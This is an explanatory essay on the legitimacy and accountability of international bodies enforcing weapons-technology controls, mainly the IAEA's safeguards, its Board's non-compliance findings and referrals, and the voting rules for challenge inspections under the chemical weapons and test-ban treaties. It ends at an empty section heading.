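# Legitimacy and accountability of international forces enforcing technology controls

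## What enforcement bodies exist, and what it means to call them legitimate and accountable

A technology control is an international rule that forbids or limits making, holding or trading a dangerous technology. The best-known controls cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and published proposals would extend controls to advanced artificial intelligence. Several bodies share enforcement. Inspectors report what they find, and a governing board of member states judges whether a country has broken its obligations. The UN Security Council may then authorise force, and if it does, individual states supply the soldiers.

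No standing international force polices a technology. According to UN Peacekeeping, which runs the UN's field missions, the UN has no army or police of its own and asks its members for personnel for each mission. The Heritage Foundation's *Time for a New United Nations Peacekeeping Organization* quotes a UN report as saying that the UN "does not wage war" and leaves enforcement to coalitions of willing states, acting with the Security Council's authorisation.

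### The bodies and the steps of enforcement

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is an inspection body that checks compliance and reports its findings but has no troops. It uses accounting, monitoring and inspection measures, called safeguards, to verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It can ask for access to a site but cannot force entry. When its work raises questions within the Security Council's competence, the IAEA's Statute requires it to notify the Council, but the agency does not control what happens next.

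The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has overseen the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Its inspectors verify the destruction of chemical arsenals and visit civilian chemical plants. Under the treaty, a member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member state. Members can suspend an offender's rights and take a grave case to the UN. The OPCW cannot seize a weapon that a state refuses to give up.

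The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization exists so far only as a preparatory commission, because the treaty, open for signature since 1996, still lacks ratifications that it needs to enter into force. The commission runs a worldwide network of stations that pick up the seismic waves, sounds and radioactive traces of a nuclear explosion. It passes the data to states, which draw their own conclusions. Until the treaty takes effect it cannot send inspectors to the place of a suspected test. (The ban on biological weapons has no inspection body at all.)

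The UN Security Council has fifteen members and a much wider remit. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can impose binding measures on any state, from sanctions to military force. Each of its five permanent members can veto a substantive decision. The Council can carry out very little itself because it depends on governments for soldiers.

Enforcing a technology control therefore takes five steps. Someone must gather evidence at the site, a governing organ must formally decide that it shows a violation, a competent body must authorise force, an armed contingent must carry out the order, and someone must answer for the resulting harm to people and property. None of the four bodies exists to perform the fifth step. At each step a mandate, the legal text that gives a body its powers, also limits them. One step does not lead automatically to the next. In June 2025, after years of deliberation,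 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations but put off reporting the matter to the Council, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026). The referral came almost fifteen months later, on 9 September 2026.

### Legitimacy

People ordered to open a laboratory to foreign inspectors, or to stop work in it, may think the order is mistaken. Legitimacy concerns whether they have any reason to comply besides fear or advantage. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of the word. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and imposing penalties for breaking them. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe that it has this right. People can trust a corrupt institution or despise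 a fair one, so evidence of legitimacy in one sense is weak evidence of it in the other.

When a body has the right to rule, those under its rules have a reason to comply whether or not they like each rule. A club member who agreed to the rules has a reason to follow even one he finds silly. Similarly, a government has a reason to admit inspectors from such a body even when it is sure that their suspicion is unfounded.

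Treaty bodies usually base their claim to authority on the consent of the states that signed. Buchanan and Keohane think this is not enough, because a government that abuses its own people has no authority to pass on. They also reject requiring every state's consent, since that would let tyrannies veto an institution's legitimacy. They consider the continuing consent of democracies a better standard and presume that an institution without it is illegitimate, but they don't think it is sufficient. A weak democracy may join only because staying out would hurt it badly, officials at the end of a long chain of delegation use discretion that no voter controls, and foreigners have no vote in the democracies whose policies affect them. A world democracy would give those foreigners a vote, but there is no global public to run one.

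They remark that opposition from a democracy waging an unjust war would hardly discredit an institution set up to restrain such wars. By the same reasoning, an accused state's objection cannot by itself make an inspection or a raid illegitimate. The objection still deserves a hearing, because the state may be right about the facts.

Buchanan and Keohane add three criteria to democratic consent. Minimal moral acceptability requires that an institution not persist in serious injustices, especially violations of the least disputed human rights, such as the right to physical security. Comparative benefit requires that it provide benefits people could not otherwise get, and that no feasible and morally acceptable alternative would provide much more. Institutional integrity requires that it act in line with its professed procedures and goals.

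Their example of failed integrity comes from the enforcement of a technology control. In the 1990s, the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil under supervision to pay for food, while sanctions continued to pressure Saddam Hussein to give up his supposed weapons of mass destruction. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought humanitarian goods from 3,614. Most of these companies made illicit payments to the regime in return for the business. Buchanan and Keohane think it more damning that neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's own accountability procedures.

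Outsiders can seldom check these things for themselves, so the standard also requires transparency and contestability. An institution must publicly justify its weightier decisions, and critics must be able to challenge its goals and how it is held accountable. Persistent refusal to release information counts against it because it gives outsiders reason to suspect the worst. Full openness is difficult for inspectors and enforcement forces. A team that published everything it saw in a weapons plant would teach others to build one, and a force that announced its target would probably lose it. Buchanan and Keohane treat the presumption of openness as very strong but rebuttable. To rebut it, the designer of a force would have to specify which secrets expire and who outside the force may see them until then.

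The three criteria are matters of degree. On their account, a body that fails one or two of them may still be legitimate if the alternative is bad enough and the body has the resources and the will to correct itself. This allowance is risky for designers of an enforcement force, because the alternative always looks bad when a technology might kill millions. The force's legitimacy therefore has to depend mostly on its proven capacity to correct itself.

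Buchanan and Keohane were also writing about institutions that, as they say in a note, generally do not wield coercive power, so a body that sends soldiers should probably treat their standard as a minimum. The Global Reflection Group's *Providing Security in Times of Uncertainty*, the work of an international panel on the monopoly of force, adds some criteria specific to force. It takes the normative view that the legitimacy of force depends on whether people control it inclusively, fairly and accountably, and on whether its use protects human rights.

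An act can be legitimate without being lawful. NATO fought Serbia in 1999 without the UN Security Council's authorisation, and an independent commission later found the war technically illegal under the UN Charter but legitimate, because its purpose was to protect an innocent population. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, cite the case as evidence that human rights norms can outweigh sovereignty in such judgements. Many states would dispute the commission's verdict, but even stating that disagreement requires distinguishing legitimacy from legality.

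Effectiveness is distinct from legitimacy, though a lasting loss of one can weaken the other. The IAEA's authority in Iran rests on a treaty that Iran ratified, but Gauquelin and Zappei (2026) reported in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* that the agency has had no access to key nuclear facilities there since Israel and the United States attacked the country. The agency still has the right to inspect, but may not keep it indefinitely. Under the test of comparative benefit, an institution that cannot do its job gradually loses part of its claim to legitimacy.

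### Accountability

An institution with the right to rule can still abuse its power. Grant and Keohane define accountability as a relationship in which some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met those standards, and impose sanctions if they have not. Accountability needs standards, information and sanctions together, so a force that reports fully to a committee is not accountable to it if the committee cannot dismiss, defund or prosecute anyone.

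This definition excludes some things that politicians call accountability. A state that bombs another to "hold it accountable" does not do so in Grant and Keohane's sense, because both sides must recognise the standard and the authority of the judge. A veto, such as the American president's, is a check rather than a form of accountability because it blocks an act beforehand. Accountability, such as impeachment, works after the fact, though the prospect of it can restrain people in advance. A permanent member's veto in the Security Council can likewise keep a mission from starting, but it provides no way to judge the mission once something has gone wrong.

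People who agree that a force must be accountable may still disagree about who should judge it. Under the delegation model, power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power; under the participation model, they answer to those their actions affect. Grant and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, where accountability to the US Treasury Secretary conflicts with accountability to the poor. The conflict could be greater for an enforcement force. The states that wrote its mandate might be satisfied with a raid on a chemical plant that put the plant's neighbours in hospital. Grant and Keohane want elements of both models, but they admit that it is hard to identify who is affected at the global level. If "affected" is defined loosely, anyone who buys petrol could claim a say in the decisions of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation.

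Power can also be delegated to a trustee rather than an agent. An agent carries out a principal's wishes, while a trustee, such as a judge, exercises judgement within an office and may have a duty to defy the people who made the appointment. Inspectors seem much more like trustees. A board that punished them for an accurate but unwelcome finding would destroy the independent judgement it employs them for. The commander of a strike is closer to an agent, and a mandate can reasonably allow him less discretion.

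Any verdict on accountability therefore depends on who is answering to whom. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) used the same six questions to assess several oversight regimes and rated the IAEA's accountability "strong", though he acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's. His evidence is that inspections yield information, the Board of Governors debates it, and the Council can impose sanctions. This evidence concerns only how states answer to the agency and the Council. The rating does not settle how the agency answers for its own conduct, or how a force acting on its findings would answer for its conduct.

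Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms that make power-holders in world politics accountable. Keohane had earlier applied a similar list to the Security Council in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (2003), using research by Charlotte Ku and Harold Jacobson. Most of these examples come from that article.

- Hierarchical: superiors discipline subordinates. When UN troops failed to protect the "safe areas" in Bosnia, no responsible official suffered punishment.
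- Supervisory: states, or one organisation, control another. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali lost his chance of a second term because the United States opposed him.
- Fiscal: funders withhold money. The Soviet Union refused to pay for the UN's operation in the Congo in the early 1960s.
- Legal: courts apply formal rules. The International Criminal Court can try individuals, but the International Court of Justice does not review whether the Council's acts conform to the Charter.
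- Market: investors and customers walk away. Keohane found this of little relevance to the Council, though it might reach a private firm that supplied an enforcement force.
- Peer: counterparts refuse support. France, Germany and Russia tried to deny legitimacy to the American attack on Iraq in 2003 and did not stop it.
- Public reputational: bad publicity costs a body its standing. Before the killings in Rwanda began, the Council quietly buried a Belgian request to strengthen the UN presence, so there was little publicity to fear.

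The first four mechanisms rest mainly on delegation, while markets, peers and reputation are forms of participation. These mechanisms constrain the Secretary-General and agencies funded by members' contributions most, and the states that make the decisions and do the fighting much less. Grant and Keohane conclude that multilateral organisations are in many respects more accountable than powerful states. In 2003, the United States had ample means and a supportive public, and was largely immune to sanction.

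In the late 1990s, almost two-thirds of the military personnel under UN command came from countries outside the Council, and these countries had no say in the initial mandate or the rules of engagement. Yet the nine countries that Ku and Jacobson studied never gave up command of the forces they nominally assigned to the UN. The Council therefore writes mandates for soldiers it does not fully control.

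Keohane judged the Council's accountability low even by standards that do not require democracy. He proposed giving the Secretary-General more authority over his staff, giving the states that supply troops and money more say, and opening the Council's proceedings to more scrutiny. None of these changes would let a person injured by an enforcement force sue anyone for the injury.

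## How the IAEA is mandated, overseen and held to account

Designers of new inspection bodies copy the IAEA more often than any other agency. It has operated for almost seventy years and has 180 member states, and written rules govern nearly everything its inspectors do. States account to the agency for their nuclear material and oversee its conduct through votes, budgets and audits. Companies and workers whose plants it inspects have hardly any direct recourse against it.

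### What inspectors may see

The IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, sets out very wide powers for inspectors. They have access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involves safeguarded material or equipment. The host government may send officials with them, provided the officials do not slow the inspectors down. The mandate comes closest to force in its provisions for protecting the agency's own nuclear material. The drafters expected the agency to hold stocks of this material and protect them against forcible seizure, and the Statute counts guards among the staff.

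These powers apply only as far as a particular project or agreement makes them relevant, and the Statute requires the agency to respect the sovereign rights of states. *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements* (Fisher and Mayhew, 2023) describes the mandate as "not self-executing". Joining the IAEA does not by itself subject a state to inspection. The state has to sign a separate safeguards agreement, which determines what inspectors can see.

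For most states, the duty to sign a safeguards agreement comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Article III requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such duty, though each has volunteered some civilian sites for safeguards. These five are also the permanent members of the Security Council, so the states that can veto its action on a nuclear case have never had to accept the full inspections that led to the case.

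The standard agreement under the NPT follows a model text from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they count, weigh and sample. The aim is to detect in good time the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which the agency sets at eight kilograms for plutonium. On a routine visit inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" in a plant, where measurements reveal most about the flow of material. They normally give 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium and a week's notice elsewhere, though the agreement also allows some unannounced visits.

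A few states have older, narrower agreements, usually because a supplier insisted on safeguards as a condition of selling a reactor or fuel. Inspectors in these states may check only the items listed in the agreement.

Checking declared material works poorly when a state declares only part of what it has. Iraq ran secret nuclear facilities alongside its declared ones, and they were discovered only after its defeat in 1991. In response, the Board of Governors, the agency's executive body, approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, which a state may sign in addition to its safeguards agreement. The state must then also report on uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors may visit any building on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice, and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of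 undeclared work. The state may protect commercial or military secrets, for example by covering equipment, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question that prompted the visit.

The NPT does not require the Additional Protocol, so a state with something to hide can decline it, though a state that accepts it is bound by it. The Protocol lets inspectors see more, but according to Fisher and Mayhew it does not change how the agency handles disputes or non-compliance, so the Board still judges the inspectors' findings by the older rules.

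### Special inspections and North Korea

INFCIRC/153 allows the agency to seek access beyond the strategic points through a special inspection if a state's information and explanations leave it unable to do its job. This inspection can extend to places the state never declared. The two sides must consult at once, and access still needs the state's agreement. If they disagree over whether access is needed, they can go to arbitration. But if the Board decides that access is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to grant access without delay, even while a dispute is pending.

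The agency used this procedure against North Korea in 1993. The year before, North Korea had declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times, and so might have more plutonium. In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked to inspect two sites at Yongbyon that appeared to store nuclear waste, which might have shown how much plutonium the country had made. North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. The Board looked at American satellite photographs and declared access essential and urgent. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions, and the inspectors did not get into the two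 sites.

The procedure brought a refusal of access before the Council within about seven weeks, much faster than the Board's referral of Iran three decades later. But it failed to achieve its purpose, because the plutonium question remained unresolved.

The agency has not invoked a special inspection since. Fisher and Mayhew describe the power as profoundly politicised and warn that it may weaken from lack of use. Romania's new government had itself requested a special inspection in 1992 because it suspected that the fallen Ceaușescu regime had hidden a small amount of plutonium work. After Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, the agency asked Syria for visits, was refused some of them, and reported to its Board for years without using the power. Demanding a special inspection today would be an open accusation, which is probably why Directors General have preferred quieter requests.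 A new inspection body could avoid this by making some intrusive visits routine, so that requesting one would not imply suspicion of the host.

### From the inspector's report to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it at once and reports the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the safeguards department, notes in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that the inspectors' report reaches the Director General through the deputy who runs that department.

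The agency's own penalties are mild. If the state does not correct the violation within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, may suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote, if the Board recommends it. A state that receives no assistance and does not mind losing its vote has little to fear unless the Security Council acts.

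The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 seats. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from any of eight world regions not represented among those ten. In practice the designated members always include the five recognised nuclear powers. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms under regional quotas, and they cannot be re-elected immediately in the same category. In September 2025 it elected eleven, including Niger, Saudi Arabia and Belgium, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. In 1999 members adopted an amendment to the IAEA Statute that would enlarge the Board, but it will not enter into force until two-thirds of all members accept it.

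Each Board member has one vote, and no one has a veto. Decisions on the amount of the budget need a two-thirds majority. Nearly all other decisions, including findings of non-compliance, need only a simple majority of those present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of the Board, or 24 members, so 13 governments could in principle carry a finding. Russia and China voted against referring Iran in September 2026 and lost by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Either could have vetoed a resolution in the Security Council. The General Conference approves the agency's other reports to the UN, but it cannot stop a referral because the Statute exempts reports of non-compliance from its approval.

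No member of the Board can veto its decisions, which is an advantage over the Security Council that a new inspection body should copy. But the rules give the Board little guidance on what counts as non-compliance. The Statute does not define the term, and INFCIRC/153 does not contain it. The Secretariat, the agency's professional staff, included a reference to compliance in its draft, but negotiators removed it after intensive consultations. States have also argued since the early days about whether a Director General may withhold an inspector's report and how serious a breach must be to count as non-compliance.

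By 2023 the Board had reported six states, and their cases had little in common:

- Iraq had run a secret weapons programme.
- Romania's new government had exposed its predecessor's violation, and the Board reported it for information only.
- North Korea's declarations did not match the inspectors' results, and it refused access.
- Libya was already giving up an undeclared enrichment programme in talks with Britain and the United States, and this report too was for information.
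- Iran reached the Council in 2006 after years of debate and intermittent cooperation.
- Syria followed in 2011, four years after the bombing of its reactor.

The Board has also considered violations that it never referred to the Security Council. Fisher and Mayhew attribute this to quick clarification, good cooperation or a "relatively low level of concern among Board Members". They think a loose definition may be desirable because the cases differ so much. However, it also means that a government cannot tell beforehand which breaches the Board will refer.

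### Who controls the agency

The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the General Conference's approval. The Statute places him under the Board's authority and control, but it also forbids him and his staff to take instructions from anyone outside the agency and obliges member states not to try to influence them. These clauses are in tension when a government on the Board is under suspicion or is the accuser. The Board as a whole may direct the Director General, but no single government on it may do so.

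Each member has one vote in the General Conference. The Conference may discuss anything within the Statute's scope, but on most questions it can only make recommendations. Its strongest power is over the budget, which the Director General drafts and the Board submits. The Conference can approve the budget or return it with recommendations. Budget decisions need a two-thirds majority in both bodies, so a minority in either can hold spending down.

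The Secretariat proposed increasing the 2026 budget to match inflation, but members agreed to keep it unchanged, which meant cutting the proposal by 3.8% a year, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). The regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million. Of this, €171.4 million, or 39% of operating funds, goes to nuclear verification and pays for inspections in about 180 countries. The agency must seek voluntary contributions for another €159.4 million of planned operational work that had no funding.

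The agency bases each member's share of the regular budget on the UN's scale. *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (IAEA, 2025) sets the base rate of the largest contributor, the United States, at 25% and multiplies most other members' UN rates by about 0.962 so that the total comes to 100%. China's UN rate for 2025–27 is 20.004% and Japan's is 6.930% (The Japan Times, 2024), so their base rates at the IAEA are about 19.2% and 6.7%. Many poorer members once paid a reduced share of safeguards costs, and one group still pays only 88% of its base rate. Thirty-two other states cover the difference.

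The United States and China together supply 45% of the IAEA's funding, and both have increasingly paid late, according to John Carlson and John Tilemann's 2026 column for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. Unpaid regular contributions rose from €48.8 million at the end of 2024 to €124.2 million a year later, a level the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, called unprecedented in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026). In June 2026 the Director General told the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year, according to a second EEAS statement, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

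The Statute's only remedy for late payment is to suspend a member's vote once its arrears equal two years' contributions, and the General Conference may waive the suspension if the cause was beyond the member's control. A large contributor can therefore withhold more than a year's contributions and catch up with one payment without ever losing its vote. Carlson and Tilemann call the delays bullying and say the delays risk influencing the agency's priorities. Withholding money is leverage rather than accountability, in Grant and Keohane's sense, unless the payer is applying a standard that the agency also recognises.

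Voluntary funding gives donors subtler influence over the agency. It came to €258.6 million in 2024, more than a third of the agency's revenue of €724.1 million, according to *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (IAEA, 2025). Donors can choose what to support, and Carlson and Tilemann fear that this gives donors disproportionate influence over the agency and weakens its neutrality. An enforcement force that relied on voluntary money would have a worse version of this problem, because a donor could fund operations against its rivals and decline to fund others.

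The agency's spending gets a good deal of outside scrutiny. The General Conference appoints an external auditor, who for the 2022 to 2027 accounts is India's Comptroller and Auditor General. He gave the 2024 accounts an unqualified opinion, meaning that they present the finances fairly, but criticised the agency for awarding building contracts without competition, which left it dependent on a few suppliers. In the same accounts, the Secretariat disclosed that it had by mistake overstated cash surpluses in several years between 2017 and 2023. This is the kind of self-correction that Buchanan and Keohane ask of a legitimate institution.

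But auditors mostly look at management and money. The performance audits published with the 2024 accounts covered construction, a programme on nuclear techniques in fields such as farming and health, and joint work with the UN's food agency. None dealt with safeguards. A clean audit opinion doesn't show that inspectors went to the right places or drew the right conclusions.

An internal oversight office carries out audits and evaluations and investigates misconduct, but it answers to the Director General, so it is badly placed to investigate him. Staff and former staff can take the agency to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which can overturn a dismissal and award compensation. This is the only court with regular jurisdiction over the agency's treatment of individuals, and it is closed to outsiders, such as a company that loses a trade secret through an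 inspection.

The secrecy rules are meant to prevent such a loss. The Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn in their work. INFCIRC/153 goes further and bars the agency from sharing what it learns through safeguards, except with the Board and staff who need it. The agency may publish summary figures on a country's nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the country agrees. Without such promises, few governments would let inspectors into their enrichment plants. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing the agency's conclusions. Because the Board meets behind closed doors, the public often learns how governments voted from diplomats who talk to reporters.

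### What an inspected state can do

A state has some say over which inspectors it receives. The Director General proposes inspectors by name, with their nationality and qualifications, and under INFCIRC/153 the state has thirty days to say whether it accepts each one. It can also ask him later to withdraw an inspector. The Additional Protocol makes refusal slightly harder by treating three months' silence as consent. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. The right to refuse protects states against spies and inspectors they have reason to distrust, but it is easy to abuse. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The agency condemned the decision but could no longer send them.

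INFCIRC/153 also lets a state claim for damage from safeguards work. The state and the agency must settle such claims against each other under international law, except for damage from a nuclear accident. For nuclear accidents, the agency and its officials get the same protection against third-party claims as the state gives its own nationals. The clause on other damage sets no amounts and creates no claims office, and private parties cannot claim under it. If an inspector broke a machine, the owner would have to persuade his government to take up the case, and the agency's immunity would normally keep him from suing in a local court.

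Paragraphs 20 to 22 of INFCIRC/153 set out three stages for settling other disputes. First, the state and the agency consult. The state may then ask the Board to consider a question about the agreement, and the Board must invite the state to take part in the discussion even if the state has no seat on the Board. Finally, either side may go to arbitration. The state and the agency each name an arbitrator, and those two choose a chairman. If a place is still empty after thirty days, the President of the International Court of Justice can fill it. The tribunal's decisions bind both sides.

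Neither the IAEA nor any state has ever used arbitration under a safeguards agreement. Fisher and Mayhew think it could suit a case in which a state obstructed inspectors for a long time without any sign of diversion. They explain that both sides hold back because losing would damage the agency's credibility and might make a state look petulant, while a win for a state might encourage others to bring frivolous cases. Directors General have found private diplomacy safer.

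### The finding that no tribunal may review

Paragraph 22 makes one exception to arbitration, for disputes about a Board finding under paragraph 19 or any action the Board takes because of it. Paragraph 19 covers the most serious decision the agency can take. If the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons, the Board may report the state to the Security Council.

According to Fisher and Mayhew, the negotiators debated whether arbitrators should hear disputes about diversion. They adopted the Secretariat's proposal to exclude such disputes so that arbitration would not detract from the agency's own power to judge non-compliance. None of the six states that the Board reported could have taken its case to arbitrators.

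The burden of proof is also on the state. The Board only has to find that the agency cannot rule out diversion, not that diversion took place. Fisher and Mayhew point out that a war could lead to the same finding by keeping inspectors away from a plant, even if the government had done nothing wrong. Paragraph 19 tells the Board to consider how much assurance the inspections have given and to allow the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, but the Board itself decides whether it has met these requirements.

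The International Court of Justice offers limited recourse against the agency. The IAEA Statute refers disputes about its meaning to the Court, but only states can be parties to a case there, so a government cannot sue the agency. The Board or the General Conference may ask the Court for an advisory opinion, with the UN General Assembly's authorisation. An accused state would therefore need the support of majorities of other governments before the Court examined the agency's conduct.

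There are decent reasons for the exclusion. Arbitration takes months, and a state could move or hide nuclear material in that time. The finding also has limited legal effect by itself, since the Security Council decides for itself how to respond. In this respect it is roughly like a grand jury's indictment, which needs no appeal because a trial follows.

No trial follows a finding of non-compliance by the IAEA's Board, because the Security Council is not a court. Governments can treat the finding as a verdict without waiting for the Council. In *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, Alvira (2026) cites reports that Israel timed its June 2025 strikes on Iran to follow the Board's resolution, adopted a day earlier, and used it to justify war. She stresses that such a finding does not confirm a secret weapons programme.

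If an enforcement force's mandate made a finding of this kind the trigger for a raid, no independent person would have checked the facts before the raid, and an innocent state would have nowhere to prove its innocence afterwards. A small standing panel with security clearance could review the evidence within days or, if even that was too slow, review the case after the raid and award compensation. The IAEA's rules provide for neither kind of review, so anyone copying them for an armed force would have to add both.

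### Is the Board too political?

Iran's mission in Vienna called the September 2026 referral "political" (The Express Tribune, 2026). In his *Ambassador's Statement* to the General Assembly the previous November, Iravani (2025), Iran's UN ambassador, had demanded that the agency's reports stay free from political influence. The mission's complaint was about governments' votes, while Iravani's was about the work of the agency's staff. Alvira thinks confusing the two damages the whole system. The Secretariat has the technical task of establishing whether a state has accounted for its material and let inspectors in. The Board then decides whether the findings amount to non-compliance, and she accepts that its decision can be political.

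There are good reasons for this division. Somebody has to judge whether a late declaration is carelessness or concealment, and whether a referral would bring a government back to the table or drive it out of the treaty. Inspectors have no special competence in making these judgments and would lose their reputation for neutrality if they tried, while elected governments at least have to defend their votes.

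The defence fits the wording of the rules less well. Under Article XII.C, the Board *shall* report non-compliance that it has found, which leaves no room for political judgement once the finding exists. Under INFCIRC/153, the Board *may* report when the agency cannot verify that no diversion occurred. The Board relied on such latitude when it put off reporting Iran in 2025. If it presents a finding as the plain application of a legal duty but treats the timing of the report as a matter of diplomacy, it should expect the accused state to call the whole process political.

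The uneven record is a bigger problem than the presence of politics. It was sensible to treat Romania and Libya gently, because both were cooperating and a harsh response would have discouraged other governments from confessing. Any state can earn leniency by cooperating, but not by raising little concern among Board members, which may only mean that the violator has friends on the Board. Because the proceedings are secret, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether cooperation or low concern explains why a particular state was treated leniently.

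So the charge that the Board is political does not discredit the inspectors' findings, and Iran still owed the inspectors answers. But the charge is a reason not to let a Board vote alone trigger anything as grave as an attack. The Board could answer much of the criticism by publishing criteria for referral and explaining how it applied them to each violation, including when it decided not to refer the state.

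## Deciding to inspect a suspected site and to declare a violation

Because routine inspections can miss undeclared weapons work, as they did in Iraq before 1991, treaties also let states ask for an inspection of a suspected site. The drafters have to decide how easily such an inspection can start. A government that can start one alone may use it to harass a rival or spy on its bases, but if many governments have to agree first, a violator's allies may block the inspection.

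The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty argued until the last weeks of the talks in 1996 over whether an inspection should need the governing council's approval. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, calls the alternatives a "red light" rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it, and a "green light" rule, under which it cannot begin until the council approves.

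### Two voting rules

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's red-light rule, a challenge inspection of a declared or undeclared site goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. *Article IX* gives the Council 12 hours to decide and lets it stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This requires the votes of three quarters of all Council members, and neither the accusing state nor the accused state takes part in the decision. The Council has 41 members, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page, so 31 must vote against the inspection.

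Under the test ban treaty, which is not yet in force, an inspection goes ahead only if the Executive Council approves it. At least 30 of the council's 51 members must vote in favour within 96 hours of the request, according to the text printed in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996). The state requesting the inspection and the state to be inspected may join the discussion but not vote.

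| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| If the Council does nothing | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop it | 30 to approve it |
| Members who can settle the matter by not voting | 11, in favour of inspection | 22, against inspection |
| Time for the decision | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Possible penalties for an abusive request | Paying some or all of the cost | Paying for preparations; losing the right to request inspections or to sit on the Council for a time |

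The two thresholds are almost the same number, but a government that abstains, or whose ambassador cannot get instructions overnight, helps the accuser under the chemical treaty and the accused under the test ban. Western states hold ten of the 41 seats on the OPCW's Council, so with one more state they could prevent any request from being blocked. Their ten seats on the test ban Council would leave them 20 votes short of approving one. If accuser and accused both sit on the Council, the number of other members that must withhold their votes falls to nine to let an inspection go ahead at the OPCW, and to 20 to block one under the test ban.

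In the test ban talks, the United States wanted a "red light" procedure, under which an inspection would go ahead unless the Council voted to stop it, because it feared that evidence would disappear while governments argued. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel were more worried about harassment and spying, and wanted inspections to require approval by two thirds or three quarters of the Council. The chairman proposed a simple majority of 26 votes. Both the United States and China had treated the issue as one that could break the treaty. China refused to sign on the chairman's terms, and the United States eventually accepted a threshold of 30 votes.

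Australia had proposed that an inspection go ahead unless two thirds of the Council objected, if the request relied on data from the treaty's own monitoring stations. A request that relied only on a government's own intelligence would have needed approval from two thirds. The final treaty accepts both kinds of evidence under one rule, because the United States had insisted on being able to use its intelligence. Australia's version seems better, because every member can check the station data, while a satellite image or an intercepted call comes from a government that may have reasons to mislead.

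The stricter test ban rule is easier to defend when the inspections are compared. A challenge inspection under the chemical treaty lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to an extension (Tucker 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). A test ban inspection can last 60 days, and the Council can add another 70. The test ban's voting rule also changes during the inspection. The team reports within 25 days of approval and then continues unless 26 Council members vote to stop it, but it needs 26 votes in favour to drill or to stay beyond the 60 days. The Council must therefore approve more intrusive work separately, and a small group of objectors cannot end an inspection that has already begun.

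The penalties for abuse seem to be the wrong way round. Under the test ban, where an accuser must first persuade 30 governments, the Council can bill it for the preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and to serve on the Council. Under the chemical treaty, where one government can start an inspection alone, the only penalty that Article IX names is paying some or all of the cost, which a wealthy state would hardly notice. A designer who wanted inspections to be easy to start could combine the chemical treaty's vote with the test ban's penalties. Those penalties would have to apply only to bad faith, because governments that could be punished for honest mistakes would report only what they could already prove.

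### Protecting secrets during the visit

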